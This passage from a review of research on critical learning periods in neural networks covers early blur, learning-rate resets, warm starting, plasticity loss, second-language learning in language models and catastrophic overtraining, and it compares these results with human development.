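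The tables were 100 by 100, with 2,000 of the 10,000 entries visible. Networks trained first on a table of rank 10 for varying lengths of time, then on a table of rank 5 for 30,000 epochs. Without training on the rank 10 table, the error was 0.795 at depth 1, 0.053 at depth 2 and 0.0001 at depth 3.

Long training on the first table raised the final error of the deeper networks, more at depth 3 than at depth 2. It did not affect the network of depth 1, because that network changes only the observed entries and so fills in the hidden ones badly in any case.

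At depth 3, up to about 10,000 epochs of early training did no harm, because few features had grown by then. After longer training, many of the old features were active, and the network kept using them to fit the new table. As a result, the network matched the visible entries but no longer found the simple solution that predicts the hidden ones. Early training on a table of rank 2 or 5 did no harm, because it left no surplus features.

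The effect also disappeared when 3,000 or 4,000 entries of each table were visible. The network then ended with exactly five features, however long it had trained on the first table. This may be because a table of this size and rank 10 has 1,900 independent numbers, almost enough to fit 2,000 visible entries without getting the hidden ones right. It can't fit 4,000 entries so easily, so the surplus features cause errors that training can detect and remove.

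Critical periods have a different cause here than in the pathway model. The network keeps what it learned early because the later data are too scarce to change it. Plentiful data would remove the harm, so it isn't permanent in every sense.

The change from rank 10 to rank 5 is a poor model of early blur, because blurred pictures contain less detail than clear ones, whereas the harm here came from a first task that was more complex than the second. In another experiment, which is a closer match, networks trained first on 1,000 entries of a table and then on 1,500 entries of the same table, including the original 1,000. The deeper networks again did worse after a long first phase, even though all the entries in it were correct. In both experiments the early phase always began at epoch 0, so they test the length of a deficit but not its timing.

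The equations for matrix completion require balanced starting weights. *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge* solves the two-layer case for a wider range of starting weights, including those learned on an earlier task, without assuming that they are already aligned with the features.

### A model from statistical physics

*A Minimal and Flexible Model for Investigating Critical Learning Periods* (Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe, CCN 2024) presents a nonlinear theory. A *teacher* network with fixed weights labels random inputs, and a *student* network learns to reproduce the labels. When the number of inputs is very large, methods from statistical physics give exact equations for the student's average error on new examples.

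In one experiment, the student first learned from a distorted teacher with weights

$$\widetilde W=\gamma W^{*}+\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,Z$$

Here $W^{*}$ holds the true teacher's weights, $Z$ is random noise and $\gamma$ measures how similar the two teachers are. After a million steps, the student switched to the true teacher for another four million. Even when the two teachers were very similar ($\gamma=0.95$), the student levelled off at a higher error than one trained only on the true teacher for four million steps.

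Lee and colleagues attribute this to saddle points, where the loss surface is almost flat but still has a way down. A student normally makes progress when its units specialise, each matching a different unit of the teacher. The researchers suggest that a disrupted student may not have fully specialised before the switch, which slows its later learning. A network can eventually leave a saddle point, so the disruption may cause a long delay instead of permanent damage.

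Their other experiment froze some of the student's units at first, much as Kleinman and colleagues froze a pathway. If the freeze lasted long enough, these units stayed inactive afterwards. Unlike in the pathway model, this can reduce performance. When the teacher's labels contain random errors, extra active units help average them out, so a student with fewer does worse on new examples. Lee and colleagues call this a "de-noising" critical period. If the labels are noisy enough, however, the inactive units eventually start to learn. Lee and colleagues also propose a "symmetry-breaking" critical period, in which the missing units would have helped the student get past saddle points, but they present these results as preliminary.

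In this theory, a critical period results from where early training leaves the weights, and the learning rule stays the same. Lee and colleagues contrast this with the view that a genetic switch permanently changes the rules of plasticity. They think their approach could explain "sleeper effects", in which the harm from an early disruption appears only much later in life. A genetic switch explains such delays poorly, but a network can develop normally for some time before its early weights lead it to a different result.

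## Whether the damage is permanent

If a critical period depends only on where early training leaves the weights, a large enough change to later training should undo the damage. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, tested this by training a ResNet-18 on blurred CIFAR-10 pictures for varying lengths of time and then on clear ones for 160 epochs. With the original learning-rate schedule, final accuracy fell as the blur lasted longer, much as Achille and colleagues had found. When Pawlak reset the learning rate to its starting value at the end of the blur, most of the drop in accuracy disappeared.

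In a second experiment, the networks first trained on clear pictures, but only 1,000 of the 50,000. A long phase of training on this small set did more harm than blur, yet resetting the learning rate removed the loss completely. Achille and colleagues had claimed that no amount of further training could overcome the effects of early blur. Whether further training can reverse most of the loss depends on the learning rate it uses.

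### Why the learning rate matters

Achille and colleagues gave every network 160 epochs of clear pictures, but the networks that first saw blurred pictures had to learn from the clear ones in much smaller steps. The learning rate falls by 3% every epoch, so a network whose blur ends at epoch 100 starts on clear pictures at about 5% of the original rate, while the control starts at the full rate. Both rates then fall at the same pace, so the blurred network's rate stays 21 times lower than the control's throughout clear training.

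Resetting the rate removes this difference, so the two networks go through the same clear training and differ only in their starting weights. The small loss that remains after a reset is therefore better evidence of a lasting effect than the larger loss in the original experiment.

Pawlak also restarted training at other learning rates, and higher rates led to better final accuracy. Restarting at 0.001 made the loss worse when the blur ended at epoch 20 or 40, because the scheduled rate would still have been about 0.054 or 0.030, respectively.

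This affects how to interpret the original control, which kept the learning rate at 0.001 throughout. Achille and colleagues chose that rate because it let their networks converge without much overfitting. But Pawlak's restarts suggest that a rate high enough to train a fresh network may be too low to retrain one already shaped by blur. A direct test would keep the rate at 0.001 during the blur and raise it afterwards.

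### Other kinds of corruption

Pawlak also tested 17 standard image corruptions, each at level 5, the highest on the usual severity scale. Pixelation had to be extrapolated to level 9 to match the original blur. With the original decreasing learning rate, the 17 corruptions formed three groups.

| Loss of final accuracy | Corruptions during early training |
|---|---|
| None measurable | brightness, saturation, spatter |
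| Under 2 percentage points | Gaussian, defocus, motion and zoom blur; fog, frost and snow; impulse noise |
| Over 2 percentage points | pixelation, JPEG compression, elastic distortion, glass blur; Gaussian and speckle noise |

The most harmful group includes corruptions that remove fine detail, such as pixelation, and others that add false detail, such as Gaussian noise. False detail can evidently do as much damage as missing detail. But impulse noise, which also adds false detail, did less harm than Gaussian noise, so whether a corruption removes or adds detail doesn't fully explain the grouping.

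The damage also depends on severity. At level 5, a long phase of Gaussian noise did more harm than pixelation or Gaussian blur, but at level 9 it did the least harm of the three. Pawlak expects that even stronger noise would eventually do less damage, because the pictures would contain almost no information about their classes. They would then be close to the pure noise that Achille and colleagues found less harmful than blur.

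Overall accuracy can remain high and hide some of the harm. When Pawlak corrupted the pictures of only some classes, networks later mistook many pictures from the untouched classes for members of the corrupted ones. When five of the ten classes were corrupted, the networks mistook pictures from each half for members of the other, but did not confuse the always-clear classes with one another. Pawlak writes that resetting the learning rate helps less after this kind of corruption, but gives no figures.

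Raj and Gandhi (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, question whether the lasting effect of blur is necessarily bad. They reduced the blur in two stages over the first 40 of 200 epochs and kept showing some blurred pictures afterwards. This raised a ResNet-18's error on clear pictures from 5.2% to 6.9% but lowered its error on corrupted ones from 25.0% to 18.8%. Most of this benefit doesn't require an early deficit. In a separate comparison, a network trained with 20% of its pictures blurred throughout had an error of 18.0% on corrupted pictures, against 17.6% for the gradual schedule, and it did better on clear ones.

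Switching abruptly to only clear pictures after just 20 epochs of blur raised the error on clear pictures to 20.2%. Raj and Gandhi attribute this to forgetting, but forgetting how to recognise blurred pictures shouldn't make a network worse at clear ones. The result also conflicts with the recovery that Achille and colleagues saw after blurs of this length.

### Recovering face recognition

Wang, Cao and colleagues had already proposed, in *A critical period for developing face recognition* (2024), that the learning rate explains critical periods. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise 50 people from pictures that emphasised either the eyes or the mouth, then switched to full faces. A network trained on full faces from the start reached 87.3% accuracy. One that began with mouths reached 84.7% if the switch came within about the first 30 epochs, when learning was fastest. A later switch brought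 no improvement and could reduce accuracy.

During training, an adaptive rule lowered the learning rate to below 0.001 by epoch 80. When Wang and colleagues raised the rate again, the network resumed learning. Restarting at 0.01, the original rate, reduced accuracy more at first than restarting at 0.001, but led to higher final accuracy.

They also tried to restore the skill without changing the rate, through *knowledge distillation*, in which one network learns to imitate another. The impaired network learned to focus on the same parts of a picture as the network trained on full faces. This raised its accuracy to 80.8%, about the same as restarting at a rate of 0.001 (80.5%).

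Wang and colleagues' measurements suggest that the learning rate does not fully explain the critical period, although they call it a "full computational account". They used heat maps to estimate how much each part of a face contributed to the network's answer. The eyes scored 124 in the network trained on full faces and 76 in the mouth-trained network after a late switch. Restarting the learning rate at 0.01 raised the second score to 97, closing only about two fifths of the gap. A network can therefore recover much of its accuracy while still relying on the features it learned first.

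The researchers compare the low learning rate to the reduced rewiring of an adult brain, and note that scientists have reopened critical periods in adult animals. This comparison weakens the argument by Achille and colleagues that critical periods can arise without anything like a brain's biochemical controls, because a schedule that lowers the learning rate is also an external control on plasticity. Only the experiments with a fixed rate show that a critical period can occur without such a control.

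### Training noise as temperature

A higher learning rate also makes training noisier. Each step uses a random batch of pictures, so its direction differs somewhat from the one that the whole training set would give, and a larger step magnifies the difference. Physicists describe the strength of random motion as temperature. *Non-Equilibrium Stochastic Dynamics as a Unified Framework for Insight and Repetitive Learning* (2026) gives a similar quantity for training:

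$$T\propto\eta\,\sigma^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise from the batches. Resetting the learning rate raises the temperature.

In a conversation on the forum LessWrong, Garrett Baker and kave considered an explanation of critical periods that Baker based on singular learning theory, a statistical theory of models in which many settings of the weights give the same outputs. In this explanation, the loss surface has two regions, one with solutions that capture fine detail and one with solutions that don't. Training moves easily between them at a high temperature but rarely at a low one. A network that has seen only blurred pictures therefore stays in the region without fine detail if the temperature is low when training switches to clear ones.

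The theory ranks regions by their *free energy*:

$$F=n\beta L+\lambda\log n$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $L$ is the loss, and $\beta$ is one divided by the temperature. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ is lower for simpler solutions. Training should favour the region with the lowest $F$. As the temperature falls, $\beta$ grows and the loss contributes more to $F$, so training should move towards solutions that fit better but are more complex.

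Baker's estimates of $\lambda$ rose as longer blurs lowered final accuracy, and levelled off when accuracy did. But they only roughly indicated when the critical period ended, and Baker had no reliable estimates from an undisturbed network to compare them with.

Batch size provided a better test. Smaller batches are noisier, so they should keep the temperature high and make the critical period last longer. Baker pointed out that one would normally expect the opposite, because smaller batches mean more steps per epoch, which should speed everything up. A participant, kave, bet $10 on the theory and won. The accuracy curve reached a certain bend between epochs 80 and 100 with batches of 128 pictures, and between epochs 120 and 160 with batches of 64. Measured in training steps, the period lasted about three times as long with the smaller batches.

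The temperature formula gives a rough estimate of the size of this effect. Halving the batch size doubles the variance of the noise, and a decay of 3% per epoch takes about 23 epochs to halve the learning rate. If the critical period ends at a particular temperature, halving the batch size should therefore delay its end by about 23 epochs. Baker found a delay of 40 to 60 epochs, which matches the predicted direction but not the amount. This calculation assumes that Baker used the original schedule. The evidence is also thin because it comes from one comparison, and Baker discarded another run after changes to the code had altered the settings.

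Two regions are also too few to explain why the damage grows smoothly with the length of the blur. Achille and colleagues rejected the idea of a single bad solution for the same reason. Baker's account would need many regions, each slightly worse than the last.

### Starting from a trained network

Pawlak's second experiment, with early training on 1,000 clear pictures, is an example of *warm starting*, which means continuing to train an existing network when new data arrives. Engineers would like to do this instead of starting again, but *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019) showed that it can produce a worse network than starting again. A ResNet-18 trained on half of its CIFAR-10 training pictures and then on all of them reached 51.7% accuracy on new pictures, compared with 56.2% for one trained on all of them from the start. Both networks fitted their training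 pictures equally well. Warm starting did not significantly harm logistic regression, a simpler method whose loss surface has no separate valleys.

These networks were trained at a fixed learning rate of 0.001, the same as in the original critical-period control. Ash and Adams then tried learning rates up to 0.1 and various batch sizes. Some warm-started networks did as well as fresh ones, but they took about as long to train. Their final weights had little relation to their starting weights, so they had in effect lost the first round of training and started over.

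Resetting the learning rate may work the same way after blur. If so, the network has replaced its early learning rather than repaired it. Pawlak didn't compare the weights before and after the reset, so this remains open.

Ash and Adams found a gentler remedy, which they call *shrink and perturb*. Before each new round of training, they multiply every weight by a number $c$ between 0 and 1 and add a little random noise $\epsilon$:

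$$w\leftarrow c\,w+\epsilon$$

In a simple network, shrinking all the weights leaves the predicted class unchanged but makes the network less confident. A warm-started network receives much stronger corrections from new pictures than from familiar ones, which makes it learn differently from a fresh network. The lower confidence evens out these corrections. The network then does about as well on new pictures as a fresh one, and still trains faster.

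*A study on the plasticity of neural networks* (Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) gave Pawlak the idea of changing the learning rate. The paper distinguishes three problems that people describe as an inability to learn. A network may be unable to fit new training data, may fit it only slowly, or may fit it perfectly but do poorly on examples it wasn't trained on. Warm starting causes the third problem.

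Their explanation is that training first explores the loss surface and then settles into one valley. A trained network already ignores many irrelevant details, such as backgrounds, so its corrections are less noisy, and it explores less before settling in a narrower valley. Narrower valleys tend to give worse results on new examples. A tenfold higher learning rate in the second round reduced the gap substantially. They suggest the rest remained because the network never settles at a constant high rate. Pawlak's reset, in which the rate starts high and then falls, closed the whole gap, which fits this explanation.

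Pawlak regards warm starting as a kind of deficit, but it may harm different layers than early blur does. Berariu and colleagues closed the gap by giving the upper layers new random weights, but they could keep only the first few layers. After early blur, even the first layer's filters stay smooth, although the Fisher information suggests that the middle layers are the ones that fail to develop. Lasting harm in the lower layers might explain why a reset completely repairs the damage from warm starting but only partly repairs the damage from blur. Pawlak didn't compare the layers, however.

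### Loss of plasticity

Networks can also become worse at learning without any deficit. In *loss of plasticity*, a network's ability to learn new tasks declines as it works through a long series of them. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on thousands of short tasks, such as telling cats from houses. The networks classified up to 88% of the test pictures correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, or worse than one.

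Another experiment by Dohare and colleagues shows a limit to learning-rate resets. They trained a network on five classes of pictures and then added five more at a time until there were 100, resetting the learning rate to 0.1 with each addition. At first the network did better than networks trained from scratch on the same classes, but it fell behind after 40 classes and ended 5% less accurate.

Inactive units may be part of the reason. The proportion of units active less than 1% of the time grew rapidly during training. If a unit's output is zero for every picture, the corrections to its incoming weights are zero at any learning rate. Dohare and colleagues therefore kept giving new random weights to the least-used units, about one unit in the last layer every 200 steps. This method, *continual backpropagation*, eliminated the loss of plasticity.

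Networks also seem to lose more plasticity when tasks change suddenly. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, blended each task into the next and found much less loss. But Berariu and colleagues still saw harm when they moved smoothly from half the training images to all of them.

Researchers still don't know the precise cause of plasticity loss, according to *AltNet* (2025). New remedies often replace or adjust weights, as in *FIRE* (2026). Its experiments also raise the learning rate again for each new batch of data.

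Loss of plasticity differs from a critical period in that no single stage of training causes it, and Dohare and colleagues say it may not occur at all over a small number of tasks. The data in the blur experiment change only once, so its networks may keep their general ability to learn even if the blur leaves a lasting trace. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, found this combination in speech-recognition networks that switched languages. The networks kept traces of the first language in their lowest layers but learned the second almost perfectly.

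### Critical periods without a deficit

*One Period to Rule Them All* (Fukase, Gama and colleagues, 2025) uses "critical period" differently, to mean the early epochs in which a computationally intensive training method still improves the final result. The purpose is to save computing time, and the network is not disrupted.

In their main experiment, Fukase and colleagues showed a ResNet-32 three randomly altered copies of each CIFAR-10 picture per epoch instead of one. This improved accuracy by about one percentage point but tripled the training time. They then tried every possible epoch for switching back to one copy. Switching at epoch 24 of 200 kept most of the benefit, and later switches added too little accuracy to justify the extra training time.

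To find this point without training 200 networks, they measure *layer rotation*, which is how far the weights have turned from their random starting direction:

$$d_i=1-\frac{w_0\cdot w_i}{\|w_0\|\,\|w_i\|}$$

Here $w_0$ is the list of starting weights and $w_i$ the list after epoch $i$. The distance $d_i$ is 0 if the weights still point in their starting direction and 1 if they point at right angles to it. The researchers scale the epochs and distances from 0 to 1, fit a straight line to each window of five epochs, and end the critical period when the line's angle drops below 45°. A 45° line on these axes corresponds roughly to the average pace of change over the whole run. If the scaling uses the largest distance in that run, engineers would have to estimate that distance in advance.

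The rule picked epoch 24 in the main experiment. Across several networks and datasets, it cut the resources needed for training by a factor of up to 2.5, usually with little loss of accuracy. But a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 lost 2.4 percentage points of accuracy when the rule halved its training time.

In these experiments the learning rate stayed at 0.01 until epoch 100, so a falling rate can't explain why the extra copies stopped helping so early. But diminishing returns from a useful method differ from lasting harm caused by a deficit, and no one has yet tried using layer rotation to predict when blur stops doing damage.

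## Learning a second language late

Adults who learn a new language seldom master it as fully as people who grew up with it. Under the critical-period hypothesis, which Eric Lenneberg set out in 1967, this is because the brain learns languages most readily during a stage of childhood. Researchers who looked for the same effect in networks that learn two languages mostly found the opposite, unlike in the blur experiments.

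### The human evidence

Late learners can fall well short of native speakers. Prela, Dąbrowska and Llompart (2024), in *Beyond age*, asked Greek–English bilinguals and monolinguals to judge whether sentences were grammatical. People who had grown up with both languages did as well in English as monolinguals, but late learners scored about two standard deviations lower. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average late learner scored below about 98% of monolinguals.

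The size of the gap between late learners and native speakers depends on which native speakers researchers choose for comparison. *Is Adult Second Language Acquisition Defective?* compares two groups of native speakers on a picture-selection test of grammar. The normal range was 89 to 100 in a highly educated group and 83 to 100 in a group that better represented the British population. A learner who scored 85 would fall within the native range only for the second group.

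Researchers generally accept that an early start helps, but disagree about whether there is a critical period. If there is one, the curve relating starting age to final ability should have a bend. *Plasticity, Variability and Age in Second Language Acquisition and Bilingualism* reports evidence on both sides. Hartshorne and colleagues tested the English grammar of 669,498 people online, two thirds of them learners, and found a level stretch followed by a decline. But when Vanhove reanalysed data on Russian-speaking emigrants to Israel or North America, a straight line and a line with a bend at age 18 each explained over 60% of the variation.

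Estimates of when the critical period ends also vary. *The Critical Period Hypothesis in Second Language Acquisition* lists cut-offs between the ages of 12 and 18 years, with some for pronunciation as early as 12 months. *The Bilingual Native Speaker Competence* cites a study that puts the end at three and a half years.

The hypothesis also concerns the first language. Adults who emigrate rarely forget theirs completely, but children can. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) cites research on Korean-born people adopted in France, who no longer recognised Korean although some had lived in Korea for up to eight years. The loss may not be total, however. Plantinga and colleagues point to Korean-born adoptees in Sweden and the Netherlands who relearned Korean sound contrasts unusually fast.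 Few people lose all contact with a language at a known age, so there is less evidence on forgetting than on late learning.

Researchers also dispute the cause. On innate accounts, either the brain matures on a schedule that reduces its plasticity, for example by pruning synapses, or adults lose an inborn knowledge of grammar. On social accounts, adults may be less motivated to fit in and less immersed in the new language. On experiential accounts, learning itself reduces plasticity.

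Ellis and Lambon Ralph described in 2000 how learning could do this in a network. If a unit's output $a$ lies between 0 and 1, the usual formula multiplies the corrections to its incoming weights by $a(1-a)$. Training pushes outputs from near 0.5 towards 0 or 1, where this factor is small, so the unit changes slowly even if its errors are large. The same kind of factor lowers Fisher information as a network's predictions become more confident.

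### Five orders of exposure

Constantinescu and colleagues trained two kinds of language model from scratch. GPT-2 (137 million weights) learns to predict the next token, a word or part of one, and RoBERTa (125 million) learns to fill in hidden tokens. The researchers paired English with either German, a related language, or Finnish, an unrelated one. They used 600 million tokens per language from film subtitles, books and Wikipedia, and trained for six epochs on each language.

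All the tests were in English, so English was the second language in some experiments and the first in others. The first measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The second was BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". A model passes an item if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. The third was GLUE, a collection of comprehension tasks for which each model gets some extra training.

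| Order of training | Human counterpart | English as the second language | English as the first language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | monolingual | best | keeps improving |
| Both from the start | bilingual from birth | slightly worse than one after the other | about as good as when English is second |
| One, then the other | emigrant who loses all contact with the first language | slightly better than both from the start | almost entirely lost |
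| One, then both | emigrant who keeps using the first language | worse than one after the other in GPT-2, better in RoBERTa | kept |
| One, then the other with reduced plasticity | late learner with a less plastic brain | much worse | partly kept |

Models that learned both languages from the start ended up with slightly worse English than models that learned English second, which is the opposite of the pattern in people. The difference was more noticeable in RoBERTa than in GPT-2. GPT-2 scored about 75% on BLiMP either way, where chance is 50% and people score 89%.

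The comparison favours the late learners in two ways. Models that learned English second trained only on English in the second stage of training, right up to the test, while models that learned both languages together were still dividing their training between them. The researchers also restarted the learning rate when the second language began, which they acknowledge may have artificially raised the models' plasticity. Pawlak's experiments with blur suggest this could matter a great deal. The monolingual models' lead is also hard to interpret, because they trained on twice as much English as the others.

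The loss of the first language was much clearer. When training switched from English to German or Finnish, the models quickly forgot almost all their English, as measured by perplexity. GLUE scores fell less, probably because the extra training for those tasks let the models relearn some English.

Constantinescu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 48 epochs per language instead of six, which gave the first language more time to become established. The models still lost much of their first language, and their English was about as good whether they had learned it second or from the start.

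The choice of first language made little difference to how well GPT-2 learned English. The model first learned one of ten natural languages or Java, a programming language, and then English, with 100 million tokens per language. Perplexity was slightly lower after languages related to English, but BLiMP scores varied almost at random. Java helped more than most of the natural languages did.

### Reducing plasticity artificially

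To imitate a less plastic brain, Constantinescu and colleagues used *elastic weight consolidation*, a method for limiting what a network forgets. It adds a penalty to the loss when training on the second language begins:

$$L=L_{\text{second}}+\lambda\sum_i F_i\,(w_i-w_i^{*})^2$$

Here $w_i^{*}$ is the value of weight $i$ after training on the first language, $F_i$ is its Fisher information for that language, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty for moving a weight a given distance is proportional to its Fisher information, so training mostly changes the weights that matter least to the first language.

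With the penalty, the models showed both human effects, keeping part of their first language and learning English much less well. Training for 48 epochs didn't close the gap, so the penalty limited how good their English could become as well as how fast they learned it. Keeping the first language at the level of a monolingual model raised the loss on the second language by about 1.5, which multiplies perplexity by about 4.5.

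These results show that one change can produce both effects, but the method makes that outcome likely because it is designed to preserve earlier learning, and any weight it holds in place is less available for the new language. The researchers also chose $\lambda$ (20 for GPT-2 and 150 for RoBERTa) so that the models would end up equally good at both languages. The right strength depends on the model. *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training* (Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi, 2026) used a $\lambda$ of 20 in a tiny two-layer model, which reduced the Fisher-weighted movement of its weights by only about 6%.

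A brain may also become less plastic with age without singling out the connections that its first language uses. A general reduction in plasticity, such as a lower learning rate, would be a simpler way to imitate maturation. Constantinescu and colleagues did lower the learning rate during training, but the restart undid this just as training on the second language began.

### Telling speech sounds apart

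Children learn language from speech, and some of the earliest proposed cut-offs concern pronunciation. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (Koga, Kando and Miyao, 2025) therefore trained HuBERT, a speech network, on recordings of parents talking to young children at home. It paired English with Japanese or French, using equal amounts of both languages in each pair, 106.5 hours with Japanese and 81.6 with French.

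HuBERT learns without transcripts. The researchers hide parts of a recording, and the network predicts a label for each hidden part. The first labels come from simple acoustic measurements, and later ones come from the activity of a partly trained network.

Koga and colleagues saved the network at ten points during its training on the first language, from 5,000 steps to 120,000. From each point, they trained it for another 120,000 steps on the second language. They then tested whether it could tell English sounds apart, using 2,214 items such as "dig", "dog" and a second "dig" by another speaker. The network was right if its response to the second "dig" was closer to its response to the first than to its response to "dog".

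Networks that trained longer on Japanese or French before switching to English were generally as accurate in English as those that switched earlier, or more accurate. However, no network that began with another language did as well as one trained only on English, even if it switched after only 5,000 steps. French was usually better preparation than Japanese, probably because its sounds are more like those of English.

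The effect on the first language was also the opposite of the effect in humans. Networks whose English training stopped early improved at English while training on the other language, but those whose English training stopped late got worse unless the later training included some English. After 5,000 steps, a network has learned little English that it could forget, and it can still learn much about speech in general from any language.

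The training could have hidden a critical period because the labels for the second language came from the network saved at the switch. A network with little training probably produced poorer labels, which would put the early starters at a disadvantage that children don't have. Koga and colleagues accept that their training method may have limited the results. They also ran each condition only twice, with different random starting weights.

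### Transfer and forgetting

These networks easily learn a new language and easily forget the old one, both because the loss in the second phase counts only errors in the new language. Training keeps weights that happen to suit both languages, which is called *transfer*. It changes the others, however important they were to the first language, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. Late human learners, by contrast, keep the old language and struggle with the new one.

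Forgetting can be less complete than a performance test suggests. One of the speech-recognition networks that Plantinga and colleagues switched from German to French seemed to have lost its German completely. But when retrained on German, it reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than a network trained only on French, and in 12.8% fewer than one switched from English to French, so the advantage depended on German in particular. When the researchers swapped layers between networks, replacing the earliest layers reduced the advantage most.

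They did not lower the learning rate late in training, so a falling rate can't have preserved the traces. They argue that experience alone can make early learning last, and that any biological explanation should have to show what maturation adds. This is a good argument about adoptees, because the networks reproduced the traces that adoptees keep of a lost language. It does less to explain why adults struggle with a new language, because the network trained on German and then French ended with 93.6% accuracy in French, nearly the same as the 93.7% for one trained only on French. In three of four language pairs, the traces were strongest after a moderate amount of training on the first language and slightly weaker after more.

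Constantinescu and colleagues use their results to test what they call the strong experiential claim, that successful learning inevitably produces critical periods. One successful learner without a critical period is enough to refute it. A defender could reply that models that scored 75% on BLiMP had not learned well enough to count as successful, though they had plainly learned a good deal of grammar. The results don't refute the weaker claim that learning produces critical periods in some systems, possibly including people.

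Earlier networks did become less plastic as they learned words. Constantinescu and colleagues suggest that this happened because the networks were so small that they had little spare capacity. The type of unit may also matter, because the mechanism that Ellis and Lambon Ralph described requires units whose outputs have an upper limit, and the outputs of units in GPT-2 and RoBERTa have none.

The results do not establish that the human critical period is innate. Koga and colleagues say their results imply a need for innate mechanisms, but we can't tell from a network that lacks the effect what causes it in a brain. Constantinescu and colleagues are more cautious and call their results only weak evidence for an innate cause. The blur experiments, although they concern vision, are evidence against the claim that critical periods always require innate constraints.

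### A new language is not a deficit

Learning German first is more like training on upside-down pictures, from which networks recovered fully, than like training on blurred ones. Blurred pictures lack fine detail that the network will later need, whereas German is a complete language, and much of what a model learns from it is useful for English. Plantinga and colleagues use the same contrast to explain why early learning persists mainly in the lowest layers.

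The tests also differ, because the blur experiments measured only how well a network did on clear pictures, not blurred ones, whereas the language experiments measured both the old material and the new. The closest counterpart to the blur result would be lasting damage to the second language from learning the first. The language experiments found no such damage, whatever happened to the first language.

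A better human parallel to early blur is a child who has no accessible language. *First language acquisition differs from second language acquisition in prelingually deaf signers* points out that hearing children are almost never in this position, but some deaf children are. Koga and colleagues cite a study in which people who had learned American Sign Language from birth or early childhood did better on word structure than those who had learned it later. Neither Constantinescu and colleagues nor Koga and colleagues tried to reproduce this effect. Doing so would require first training a network on something other than language, or perhaps on text with its word order scrambled, which would remove grammar much as blur removes detail.

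### Overtrained language models

Large language models train on far more text than the models in these experiments, and very long training can make them harder to adapt. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge tested this in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026). They trained models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on a new language, Vietnamese, and measured how quickly its loss fell.

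All the models eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. This is closer to the human effect than anything in the smaller studies, and a falling learning rate can't explain it, because the researchers reset the rate for each language. But the change was small, and earlier training helped the larger models at first. The smallest model, with 5 million weights (excluding the table that represents tokens), began to decline after the first cycle, and one with 83 million only after the seventh. Models trained on all eight languages mixed together also declined, so abrupt switching between languages was not the only cause.

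Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula to the point at which the decline begins:

$$T=1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.83}$$

$T$ is the number of 5-billion-token blocks of training, and $P$ is the number of weights. Their fit predicts a decline after about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a model with a billion weights, and after about 9 trillion tokens for one with 7 billion. Both figures are extrapolations, since the largest model in the study had 314 million weights.

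In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in existing models. Developers first *pre-train* a model on general text and then *fine-tune* it, for example to follow instructions. The general abilities of OLMo-1B, a model with a billion weights, kept improving throughout its pre-training. After fine-tuning, however, the version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the version pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, and it also did worse on general tests of reasoning and knowledge. Springer and colleagues call this *catastrophic overtraining*. They did not see it in a model with 7 billion weights and the same amount of pre-training.

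They explain it with a two-layer linear network, in which strong features are learned before weak ones. Fine-tuning disturbs the weights, and in the simplest version of the theory the disturbance is random noise of size $\gamma$. If the network has $d$ inputs, learning another feature of strength $\sigma$ changes the loss after the disturbance by

$$(2d\gamma^2-\sigma)\,\sigma$$

If $2d\gamma^2 = 2$, learning a feature of strength 3 lowers the loss by 3, because its benefit exceeds the extra damage from noise, while learning a feature of strength 1 raises the loss by 1. Long pre-training adds mostly weak features, so it eventually makes the disturbed network worse even though the undisturbed one keeps improving.

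In people, a longer childhood with a first language makes that language harder to lose, whereas longer pre-training made the language models' earlier abilities easier to damage. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, longer pre-training continued to improve the new skill while some of the old ones got worse.

The length of pre-training may not be the main cause. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the problem to the falling learning rate, which lets a model move into sharper parts of the loss surface. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, sharpness stayed level while the learning rate was constant. When the rate fell, both sharpness and later forgetting rose abruptly. The timing supports their explanation, but they acknowledge that it doesn't prove causation. Springer and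 colleagues also found overtraining in small models whose learning rate always fell to zero, so the final rate alone can't explain every case.

Other training settings also matter. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), small models best balanced learning new material with keeping old knowledge when the learning rate fell only during the last 5% of pre-training, but the best model before fine-tuning came from lowering it over the last 20%. Han, Bordt and colleagues found a similar conflict in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026). In a heavily trained model with a billion weights, the usual weight decay of 0.1 gave the lowest loss after pre-training, but 0.3 led to better reasoning after fine-tuning.

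## Lesions and aphasia in language models

The experiments described so far changed a network's training data, whereas neurologists more often study injuries to brains that have already finished learning. *Aphasia* is a loss of language ability after brain damage, most often from a stroke. Several groups have recently damaged trained language models to see whether similar symptoms appear. The groups disagree about how closely the models resemble patients, largely because they measure resemblance differently.

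### What damage can show

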